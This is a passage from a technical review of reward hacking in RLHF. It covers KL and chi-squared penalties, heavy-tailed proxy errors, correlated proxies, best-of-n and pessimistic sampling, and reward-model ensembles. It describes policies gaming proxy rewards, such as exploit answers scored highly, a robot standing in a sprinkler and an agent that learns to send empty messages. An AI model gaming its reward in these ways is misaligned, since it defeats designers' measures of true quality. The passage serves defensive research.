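| Chi-squared, λ = 0.1 | 0% | 81.0% | 19.0% | 2.19 | −0.28 | 2.34 | 9.9 |

The KL-penalised policy's average V peaks at 0.083 near λ = 7.5, barely above the base policy's 0.08, while the chi-squared policy's average V peaks at 0.29. When both have an average U of 1.09, the KL-penalised policy produces 11.4 per cent exploits and the chi-squared policy 7.1 per cent.

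A KL penalty can do worse than best-of-n at the same distance from the base policy. Best-of-6 is about 0.45 nats from the base policy and has an average V of 0.23. The KL-penalised policy at that distance has an average U about 0.02 higher, but its average V is −0.30. It has the highest average U possible at that distance, which it reaches in the toy case by giving exploits more often.

The chi-squared penalty also fails when it is too weak. Lowering λ from 0.21 to 0.1 raises the average U by only 0.05 but turns a gain into a loss, so the failure can't be detected from the proxy scores here either.

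### What each limit needs from the hidden cost

Suppose designers know how far a policy has moved from the base policy, but not which answers carry the hidden cost c. Each measure of that movement gives a different upper bound on the expected cost.

| Measure of departure | Limit on the policy's expected hidden cost | What it needs | Limit for the KL policy at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio, M | E_P[c] ≤ M × E_D[c] | c is never negative and has a finite average | 1.48 |
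| Chi-squared divergence | E_P[c] ≤ E_D[c] + √(χ²(P‖D) × Var_D(c)) | c has a finite variance | 2.03 |
| KL divergence | E_P[c] ≤ (KL(P‖D) + log E_D[e^(tc)])/t, for every t > 0 | E_D[e^(tc)] is finite for some t > 0 | 2.98 |

The density-ratio limit is the quantilizer's guarantee with M = 1/q. The chi-squared limit comes from writing the increase in cost as an average under the base distribution:

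E_P[c] − E_D[c] = E_D[(P/D − 1)(c − E_D[c])].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the square root of the product of the two factors' average squares. Here, the average squares are the chi-squared divergence and the variance of the hidden cost.

The KL limit, known as the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, follows from the identity that gave the best KL-penalised policy. Replacing U/λ with tc gives E_P[tc] − KL(P‖D) = log E_D[e^(tc)] − KL(P‖P*), where P* is now proportional to D e^(tc). The inequality follows because the last term, −KL(P‖P*), is never positive.

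The last column applies all three limits to one policy, whose actual expected cost is 1.48. The density-ratio limit is exact because all the cost comes from exploits, which also have the largest density ratio. The KL limit is twice as high because a policy with a KL divergence of 0.53 nats could produce exploits 23 per cent of the time.

Unlike the density-ratio limit, the KL and chi-squared limits allow hidden costs to be negative, so they still hold when the proxy underrates some answers. But they require more knowledge of rare costs. Suppose the probability of a hidden cost above x falls as 1/x³. The average and variance are finite, but E_D[e^(tc)] is infinite for every positive t because the exponential grows faster than the probability shrinks. The KL inequality therefore gives no limit. If the probability falls as 1/x^1.5, the variance is also infinite, and only the density-ratio limit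 still applies.

### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that in the heavy-tailed case, policies can get an arbitrarily high proxy score at almost no distance from the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay, meaning that for every s > 0, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(sx), grows without limit as x increases.

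The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scores above t to g/t, where g is the desired gain. It keeps the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold unchanged. The average score rises by about g or more, because a probability of g/t has moved to scores above t. The KL divergence is at most about (g/t) × log(1/p), where p is the base probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

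As an example, let p = 1/t³ and g = 10. The average score then rises by about 15 whichever threshold the policy uses:

| Threshold t | Base probability above t | New probability above t | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The policy behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely produces an answer with an enormous score. A KL limit allows this behaviour more easily as it becomes more extreme, but a chi-squared limit rules it out.

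Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished answer. If the true objective is light-tailed, its average ends up no higher than under the base policy as the KL divergence goes to zero, while the proxy score can go to infinity. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The formula for the best KL-penalised policy also fails, because its normalising constant Z is infinite.

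Selecting answers by a threshold on the proxy, as an exact quantilizer does, leads to a similar loss. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, raising the threshold eventually brings the average V back to the base average. A cap on the density ratio still limits the hidden cost, but strong selection no longer improves V over the base average.

The result is much better with light-tailed errors. If V has no upper limit and the error is independent of it, weakening the KL penalty raises the average V without limit. This result depends on independence, which the paper states in its discussion but not in the theorem. In the toy case, scores and costs are bounded, so the tails are as light as possible, but the KL penalty hardly helps because the largest errors fall on the worst answers.

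In another example from the paper, V follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is accurate except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with variance 4. Answers with very high scores come almost entirely from this noisy middle range. Kwa and colleagues give the resulting average of V as 0, though their own numbers imply a limit of 1, because answers in that range with V near 1 need the least noise to pass a high threshold. Either way, stronger selection eventually stops improving V.

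To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

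Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and had a probability of about e^−1340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. So the heavy-tailed construction offered no advantage with the strings they found.

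These measurements cover the proxy's scores, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. They also don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since independent light-tailed errors would not produce it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value. They also stress that although the low-divergence policies exist, training may never find them. They consider failure more likely when developers hold KL divergence near a fixed target, because the policy can then keep raising its score by making rare exploits more extreme. Bounding the reward prevents this, but a share-trading agent with clipped profits, for example, would get no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses.

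### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

Setting a chi-squared limit requires knowing the variance of the hidden cost, which is hard to know directly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a correlation instead. Designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, so the paper calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 under the base policy. Such a proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the base policy.

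Let ΔU and ΔV be a policy's gains over the base policy, and let σ_U and σ_V be the standard deviations of U and V under the base distribution. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × (ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

The proof uses the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before. If u and v are U and V rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base distribution, the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward is u − rv, which has variance 1 − r². The policy can raise the average of that part by at most √((1 − r²) χ²), so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward. The bound suggests maximising E_P[U] − σ_U √(1 − r²) × √χ², where the penalty is weaker if the proxy is better correlated with the true reward.

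The toy proxy is hackable, with a correlation r of only 0.058. At the chi-squared policy's peak, the bound guarantees an average V of at least 0.18, and the actual value is 0.29. However, r is as hard to measure as a quantilizer's k, because a sample with good answers but no exploits would give a correlation of exactly 1, suggesting that no penalty was needed.

For systems that make many decisions, Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance between policies' occupancy measures instead of between their action probabilities. An occupancy measure is the distribution of situations a policy encounters and actions it takes over time, usually with more weight on earlier steps. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove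 that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in general. When a language model writes one answer to a prompt, the two distances are the same.

Nobody can calculate occupancy distances exactly in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the density ratios. They alternate between updating this network and updating the policy.

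They tested the method in five settings, in each of which the proxy leaves something out:

- In traffic control, the proxy rewards average speed, and the maximiser blocks motorway on-ramps so that the cars already on the motorway can go faster.
- In pandemic control, the proxy ignores the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose control, the proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health.
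- In language-model training, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one supplies the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

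| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

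These results support occupancy measures more strongly than they support chi-squared divergence. In glucose control, switching from actions to occupancy made a large difference, while switching from KL to chi-squared made very little. For the language model, chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. In pandemic control, a KL penalty on states alone gave the best result (−10.24). Choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which developers normally lack, so it helps that chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

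### More draws without more over-optimisation

Chi-squared penalties can also be applied at inference time, without training the model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use one to avoid the over-optimisation that occurs in best-of-n sampling at large n. They assume only that the reward model has an average squared error of ε² on the base policy's answers. They aim to do nearly as well as a comparison policy with coverage C, which is one plus its chi-squared divergence from the base policy.

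For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most of order

R × C × log(R/ε)/n + √(nε²),

where R is the highest possible reward and n is large enough relative to C. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparison policy's. The second term rises because best-of-n can make a misjudged answer up to n times as likely. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the shortfall really does grow with √n, so the decline is more than a weakness of the proof.

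Even with the best n, best-of-n leaves a shortfall that scales with ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a shortfall of √(Cε²), which scales with ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times larger. Best-of-n comes close to the optimum only if the comparison policy makes no answer much more likely than the base policy does and developers choose n well. The right n may differ from prompt to prompt, and there is no way to find it in advance.

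The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the chi-squared-penalised policy:

1. It draws N answers, scores them and uses the scores to estimate the cut-off τ.
2. It draws more answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to max{0, (U − τ)/λ}.
3. It returns the first answer it accepts.

The strength of selection now depends on λ instead of N. Extra draws only bring the output closer to a fixed policy, as they do for a quantilizer with a fixed q. Accuracy can still fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level. The procedure needs roughly R/λ draws, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas sampling from the KL-penalised policy in the same way can take e^(R/λ). If R/λ is 10, the procedure needs a few dozen draws, while sampling from the KL-penalised policy can take more than 22,000.

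Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the new method on three sets of test questions with four reward models, drawing up to 8,192 answers per question. With Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6 per cent relative to the base policy, while the new method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the new method by 12.4 per cent.

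The new method did better in eight of the twelve combinations for this language model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues tuned λ but left n at its maximum. They suspect that the gap is small because each answer is either right or wrong, and for such tasks their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal.

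### A reference policy that only imitates trusted people

All these limits measure distance from the base policy, which for a language model is usually a network trained to imitate human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to such an imitator and still do things that the people it imitates would never do.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence is not symmetric. Training an imitator keeps KL(person‖imitator) small, which heavily penalises the imitator for missing things people do but barely penalises it for giving a small probability to things they never do. Suppose a person never takes some action and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. For a policy identical to the imitator, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero but KL(policy‖person) is infinite.

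Reinforcement learning can turn this small probability into constant behaviour. The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable account of how people behave and gives more weight to accounts with shorter programs. For each account, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts whatever actions earn the highest reward. If describing the event and the switch takes b extra bits, the second account starts with about 2^−b times the weight of the first. Data from before the event cannot lower that ratio, because both accounts predict it equally well.

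Once the event occurs, a policy can follow the reward-seeking account with a total KL divergence of about b bits, however long it then continues. The argument is the reverse of the one in Cohen and Hutter's earlier safety theorem, where an agent was cautious because it considered the possibility that a new event would end all reward. Here, the imitator's uncertainty about what people might do after a new event gives a reward-seeking agent room to misbehave.

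More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A cap on the density ratio offers more protection in this situation. If the reference policy makes the switch with probability 2^-30, a policy that always makes it has a KL divergence of about 21 nats but a density ratio of about a billion. A quantilizer over whole sequences with q = 0.01 would make the switch with probability at most about one in ten million.

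Cohen and colleagues looked for a related effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the base version of Mixtral, a large open model, played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy. The design of the agent's network kept its total KL divergence from that policy below 10 or 20 nats over the conversation.

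The agent learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher usually led to an empty reply from the student, which the scoring model rated as neutral, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent used most of its KL budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations better than the agent's 85 per cent of the time when the agent had a budget of 10 nats, and 89 per cent when it had 20.

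A KL budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the reference policy does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, though they didn't check this against Mixtral's training data. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of empty messages, despite a lower KL divergence per token. This is a reason to monitor the total KL divergence for a whole conversation, since the average per token can be small even when the total is large.

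The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent exploited a simple pattern that the reference policy was too likely to continue, but it did not wait for a new event, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

The proposed remedy penalises distance from a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person's behaviour assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is among them, this probability is never higher than the person's own, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. These minimum probabilities may sum to less than one, and the system asks for help with probability equal to the shortfall. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate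 to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### How much KL penalties help in practice

Developers have reasons to use KL penalties besides limiting over-optimisation. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists stable training and fluent text among them. It also points out that a KL penalty creates a trade-off between average return and the probability of bad outputs. The best KL-penalised policy multiplies each base probability by a positive number, so it never rules out an answer that the base policy can give. Making bad answers less likely than they are under this policy lowers the penalised objective.

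Experiments disagree about how much a KL penalty helps, partly because they compare it with different alternatives. In the language-model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, a well-chosen KL penalty prevented a collapse from 16.37 to 9.16 and led to a small gain. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave no better gold score at a given distance than stopping early. Both results can be true, since a penalty may prevent a collapse without reaching a higher peak than stopping at the right time.

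*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more recent and less encouraging test. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first, and used a much larger model as the gold standard. The policies exploited the judge in much the same way with no KL penalty and with penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. These penalties may have been too weak. If the penalty applies to whole answers, λ = 0.1 lets an answer that scores one point higher than its rival become about 22,000 times as likely relative to it. A strong enough penalty must prevent exploitation, if only by preventing the policy from changing, but none of these settings did so while still improving the gold score.

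*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients during training rather than distance from the original policy. This steers the policy towards flat regions, where small changes to its parameters have little effect on the objective, and the paper links flatness to a more accurate reward model. The method did better than a KL penalty across the paper's experiments, including some in which a language model judged mathematics answers. Periodically resetting the reference policy also led to flatter regions with more accurate rewards, even though resets let the policy move further from where it started.

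*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a KL penalty restricts the policy to the wrong region, because the reward model is reliable near its own training data, which may extend well beyond the initial policy's usual answers. The paper calls an answer supported if each of its tokens could have come next in that data. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons involving supported answers, but only 58.1 per cent of those involving unsupported ones.

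Their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and, for a policy that uses only supported tokens, leaves the values of those tokens unchanged. In their experiments, it prevented over-optimisation better than the alternatives they tried. It would not help in the toy case, because four of the judge's 400 labelled answers were exploits, and these would count as supported however badly the judge had overrated them.

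## Reward-model ensembles: how several scores are combined

Most of the defences described so far depend on how common an answer is, either under the reference policy or in the labelled data. A reward-model ensemble instead compares several scores for the same answer. Each reward model in the ensemble, called a member, scores every answer, and a rule combines the scores into one number for best-of-n or reinforcement learning to optimise. If an answer exploits a flaw that only one member has, the other members should give it a low score, but if all the members share the flaw, the ensemble may be no safer than a single model.

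### Three rules and the scores that defeat them

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores r_1, …, r_J that J members give the same answer:

- the mean, r̄ = (r_1 + … + r_J)/J;
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the J scores;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r̄ − w × (1/J) Σ(r_j − r̄)², where the weight w sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer.

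Suppose three members score the answers in the toy case, and each gives good answers a 2. Exploits are still worth −10, but their scores depend on which flaws the members have. The last row adds an excellent but unusual answer worth 5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule, w = 0.1 | Variance rule, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit of one member | (9, −3, −3) | 1 | −3 | −2.2 | −15 |
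| Exploit of two members | (11, 3, −5) | 3 | −5 | −1.3 | −18.3 |
| Exploit of all three | (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Excellent but unusual | (6, 4, 0) | 3.3 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

An answer beats the good one if its combined score is above 2. The exploit with scores (9, −3, −3) loses under every rule, but it would win under the mean if the faulty member's score were above 12 instead of 9. The exploit with scores (11, 3, −5) wins under the mean and loses under the minimum. The exploit with scores (3, 3, 3) wins under every rule.

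The minimum score never exceeds an answer's true value as long as at least one member does not overrate that answer. In the table, every member overrates the exploits, but the minimum still works in two of the three cases because one score stays below 2.

The minimum also lets one member's low score rule out an answer, so it wrongly rejects the excellent answer. Adding members makes this more likely. If each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of badly underrating an unusual answer, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent with five members and 88 per cent with 20.

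The variance rule can avoid both mistakes. With any w between about 0.02 and 0.21, the good answer ranks below the excellent one and above the exploit scored (11, 3, −5). But w = 0.5, which worked best for best-of-n in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, ranks the excellent answer below the good one. The right weight also depends on the units of the scores. If every score were ten times as large, w would have to be ten times smaller. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by subtracting the standard deviation, which has the same units as the scores.

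### Putting the members on a common scale

These comparisons assume that a score of 2 from one member means the same as a score of 2 from another. Training on preference comparisons doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change the training loss, and the constant can differ between members.

The constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean, since they raise every answer's mean by the same amount, but they can make the other two rules favour an exploit. Suppose the third member adds 20 to all its scores. The exploit's scores change from (11, 3, −5) to (11, 3, 15), and the good answer's change from (2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 22). The exploit now has the higher minimum, 3 against 2, because the third member, the only one that scored it below the good answer, no longer gives either answer its lowest score. The good answer also now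 has the larger variance, 89 against 25.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each compared pair, which pulls the scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, warns that practitioners often overlook this step and that leftover constants can make the ensemble members seem to disagree far more than they do.

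### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of an answer as a random quantity with a distribution p, which the members' scores approximate. An imagined adversary can replace p with any other distribution Q, at a cost of β per unit of KL divergence. The cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

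min_Q {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p)}.

The solution uses the same identity as the best KL-penalised policy, with the signs reversed. Let Q* be proportional to p × e^(−r/β), which gives extra probability to low rewards. Writing out the divergence of Q from Q* and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)] + β KL(Q‖Q*).

The last term is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so the cautious score is −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]. For an ensemble, the expectation is the plain average of e^(−r_j/β) over the members. The formula is known elsewhere as the entropic risk measure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount of money that someone who dislikes risk would value as much as a given bet.

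Each rule corresponds to a different assumption about β or the scores:

- When β is large, e^(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the formula gives the mean. Changing p is so expensive that the adversary leaves it alone.
- When β is close to zero, the lowest score dominates the average, and the formula gives the minimum.
- When the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β). This is the variance rule with w = 1/(2β).

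With β = 5, the toy exploits scored (9, −3, −3) and (11, 3, −5) get −1.2 and −0.6, and the excellent answer, scored (6, 4, 0), gets 2.7. Both exploits therefore rank below the good answer, and the excellent answer ranks above it. Any β between about 2.3 and 21 ranks these three correctly relative to the good answer. The exploit scored (3, 3, 3) gets 3 for every β.

The variance rule is only an approximation when scores are not normally distributed, and it can be a poor one at small β. For example, all three members rate an answer scored (8, 2, 2) at least as highly as the good answer. The exact formula with β = 1 gives it 2.4, but the variance rule with the matching w = 0.5 gives it 0, which is below its lowest score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a low value.

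The derivation doesn't prove that uncertainty should lower a score. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, β log E_p[e^(r/β)], by treating e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averaging over the uncertain reward. Under this formula, disagreement raises an answer's score. With β = 5, the exploit scored (11, 3, −5) gets 6.6. They choose the pessimistic formula because they want to prevent reward hacking, so its caution comes from assuming an adversary rather than from Bayes' rule.

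They suggest setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty in training, which removes the need to tune w. A weaker KL penalty then comes with a heavier penalty for disagreement. They do this for simplicity and accept that β and the KL strength have different roles. Their paper has no experiments, so it's unclear whether this default works better than a tuned weight.

### Calibration and small ensembles

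The formula is only useful if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that the spread of its scores matches their likely error. If the spread is half the typical error, the variance, and therefore the penalty, is a quarter of what it should be. Tuning w instead of fixing it at 1/(2β) can correct for a spread that is too small by the same factor everywhere.

Hahami and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training labels. A comparison usually records only which answer won, so a near tie and an overwhelming preference get the same label. They recommend labels that include a degree of confidence and a training loss that preserves it.

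Even a calibrated ensemble usually has too few members to estimate the variance of its scores accurately. For normal scores, a variance estimated from J members has a typical relative error of √(2/(J − 1)). This is 71 per cent for five members, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take 201 members. With five members, about one estimate in four is less than half the true variance. Search makes this worse, because answers whose variance is underestimated by chance get smaller penalties and are more likely to be selected.

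Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles. The exact formula depends on finer details of the distribution, such as its skew, which are even harder to estimate. A single low score can also dominate the formula when β is small. Their version of the variance rule divides by J − 1 instead of J, which makes the penalty 25 per cent larger for a five-member ensemble at the same w.

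### Making the members differ

No rule can reject an exploit scored (3, 3, 3), so an ensemble's value depends on how often its members make the same mistake. A simple way to make them differ is to fine-tune one pretrained model several times with different random seeds. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the members had the same training data and settings, and differed only in the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

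Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also varied the training data. For each ensemble member, they randomly gave each comparison either double weight or none, so each member learned from a random selection of about half the comparisons. Coste and colleagues did not do this because training on less data made the reward models worse.

Sharing most of the network between members saves memory but may make the members too similar. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found this problem with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a shared model. The paper adds a training term that pushes the adapters' weight matrices towards linear independence. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles of small scoring networks on shared features, with a penalty that keeps each network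 close to its own random starting point. Both methods make the members' weights differ, but networks with different weights can still make the same error.

Ensemble members can also differ in their pretraining, though this takes more compute. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. When scoring the same 16 answers, reward models with different pretraining seeds gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed gave higher scores to each other's top answers, which suggests that they shared errors.

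The members can also come from different model families. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from the Llama and Gemma families of language models, using identical data and settings. The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained models already differed in the same way. Mixing families therefore adds variety, though these word rankings don't show which family is mistaken.

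Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models from several families and found that they shared some biases but not others. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, so averaging the scores would partly cancel these errors. But all five tended to prefer a direct wrong answer to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. An ensemble of these five would probably still reward unjustified confidence, which helps the toy exploit score well.

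Changing the seeds or the model family also leaves the labels unchanged, so a judge who overrates invented sources will still mislead every member.

### How much error averaging removes

Let e_j be member j's error, with its average over answers subtracted. Suppose every member's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error ē is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

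Var(ē) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²)/J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The mean score of J independent members would have a variance of σ²/J. The effective number of members is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of independent members whose mean score would have the same variance as the real ensemble's. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for samples of people who resemble one another.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
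|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four members reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones. However many members are added, they are equivalent to at most 2 independent ones, so the variance of the average error never falls below 0.5σ². Lowering the correlation among four members from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the variance more than adding any number of members at a correlation of 0.5.

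Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Both studies tested judges that gave verdicts, not reward models that gave numerical scores, but their results suggest that even models from different families share many errors.

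Unequal weights can help if designers know which members make similar errors. Suppose two of three members always make identical errors and the third member's errors are independent. If each member's error has variance σ², equal weights give the combined score an error variance of 0.56σ². Giving the two duplicates a quarter each and the third member a half reduces this to 0.5σ².

### Shared error that the scores cannot reveal

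Designers might hope to detect shared error by watching how much the members disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this doesn't work. Split each member's error into a shared part s and an individual part u_j, all independent of one another. Then

Var(ē) = Var(s) + Var(u)/J, and expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores around their mean. The shared part doesn't affect disagreement, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. Disagreement therefore measures only the kind of error that averaging reduces.

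As a result, disagreement can understate or overstate the ensemble's error. Four members with a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1 have an expected disagreement of 0.075, and the variance of their average error is 1.025. Four members with no shared error and an individual variance of 4 have 40 times the expected disagreement, but the variance of their average error is slightly smaller, at 1.

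The other rules can't remove shared error either. Adding the same error s to every member's score adds s to the minimum, to the variance rule's result and to −β log E[e^(−r/β)] for any β. These rules may still help indirectly if shared errors are larger on answers the members also disagree on, but the formulas don't guarantee this.

Afrin and Shihab then prove that shared error can't be identified from the scores alone. For any function h of the answers that averages zero over the candidates, raising the true quality by h and lowering every member's error by h leaves all the scores unchanged. In the toy case, h could be 12.87 for exploits and −0.13 for everything else. Exploits scored (3, 3, 3) would then be worth 2.87 instead of −10. The first section's conclusion that a harmful exploit can't be told from an excellent answer by its proxy score therefore also holds for any number of proxies.

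To estimate how much error the members share, designers need either outside evidence of quality or strong assumptions about how the errors arise. Outside evidence has its own errors, which can look like shared error. Suppose four members have independent errors with variance 1, and designers measure them against a reference score with independent noise of variance 1. Subtracting the same noisy reference from every member's score adds 1 to each variance and 1 to each covariance. The members' errors then appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the ensemble appears equivalent to 1.6 independent members instead of 4.

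Two references can correct this if their errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. Designers calculate the members' errors against each reference, then take the covariance between the two sets. The references' noise cancels on average in this covariance. Afrin and Shihab consider independence most credible when the references work in different ways, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer and a separate judge. Two similar language models might share the error that the designers want to find.

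### What search does to the remaining error

Best-of-n exploits whatever error remains after averaging. Afrin and Shihab consider K candidates and select the one with the highest mean score. They assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are no more likely than a normal distribution would allow. For the average error, the assumption is that

E[e^(tē)] ≤ e^(t²v/2) for every number t,

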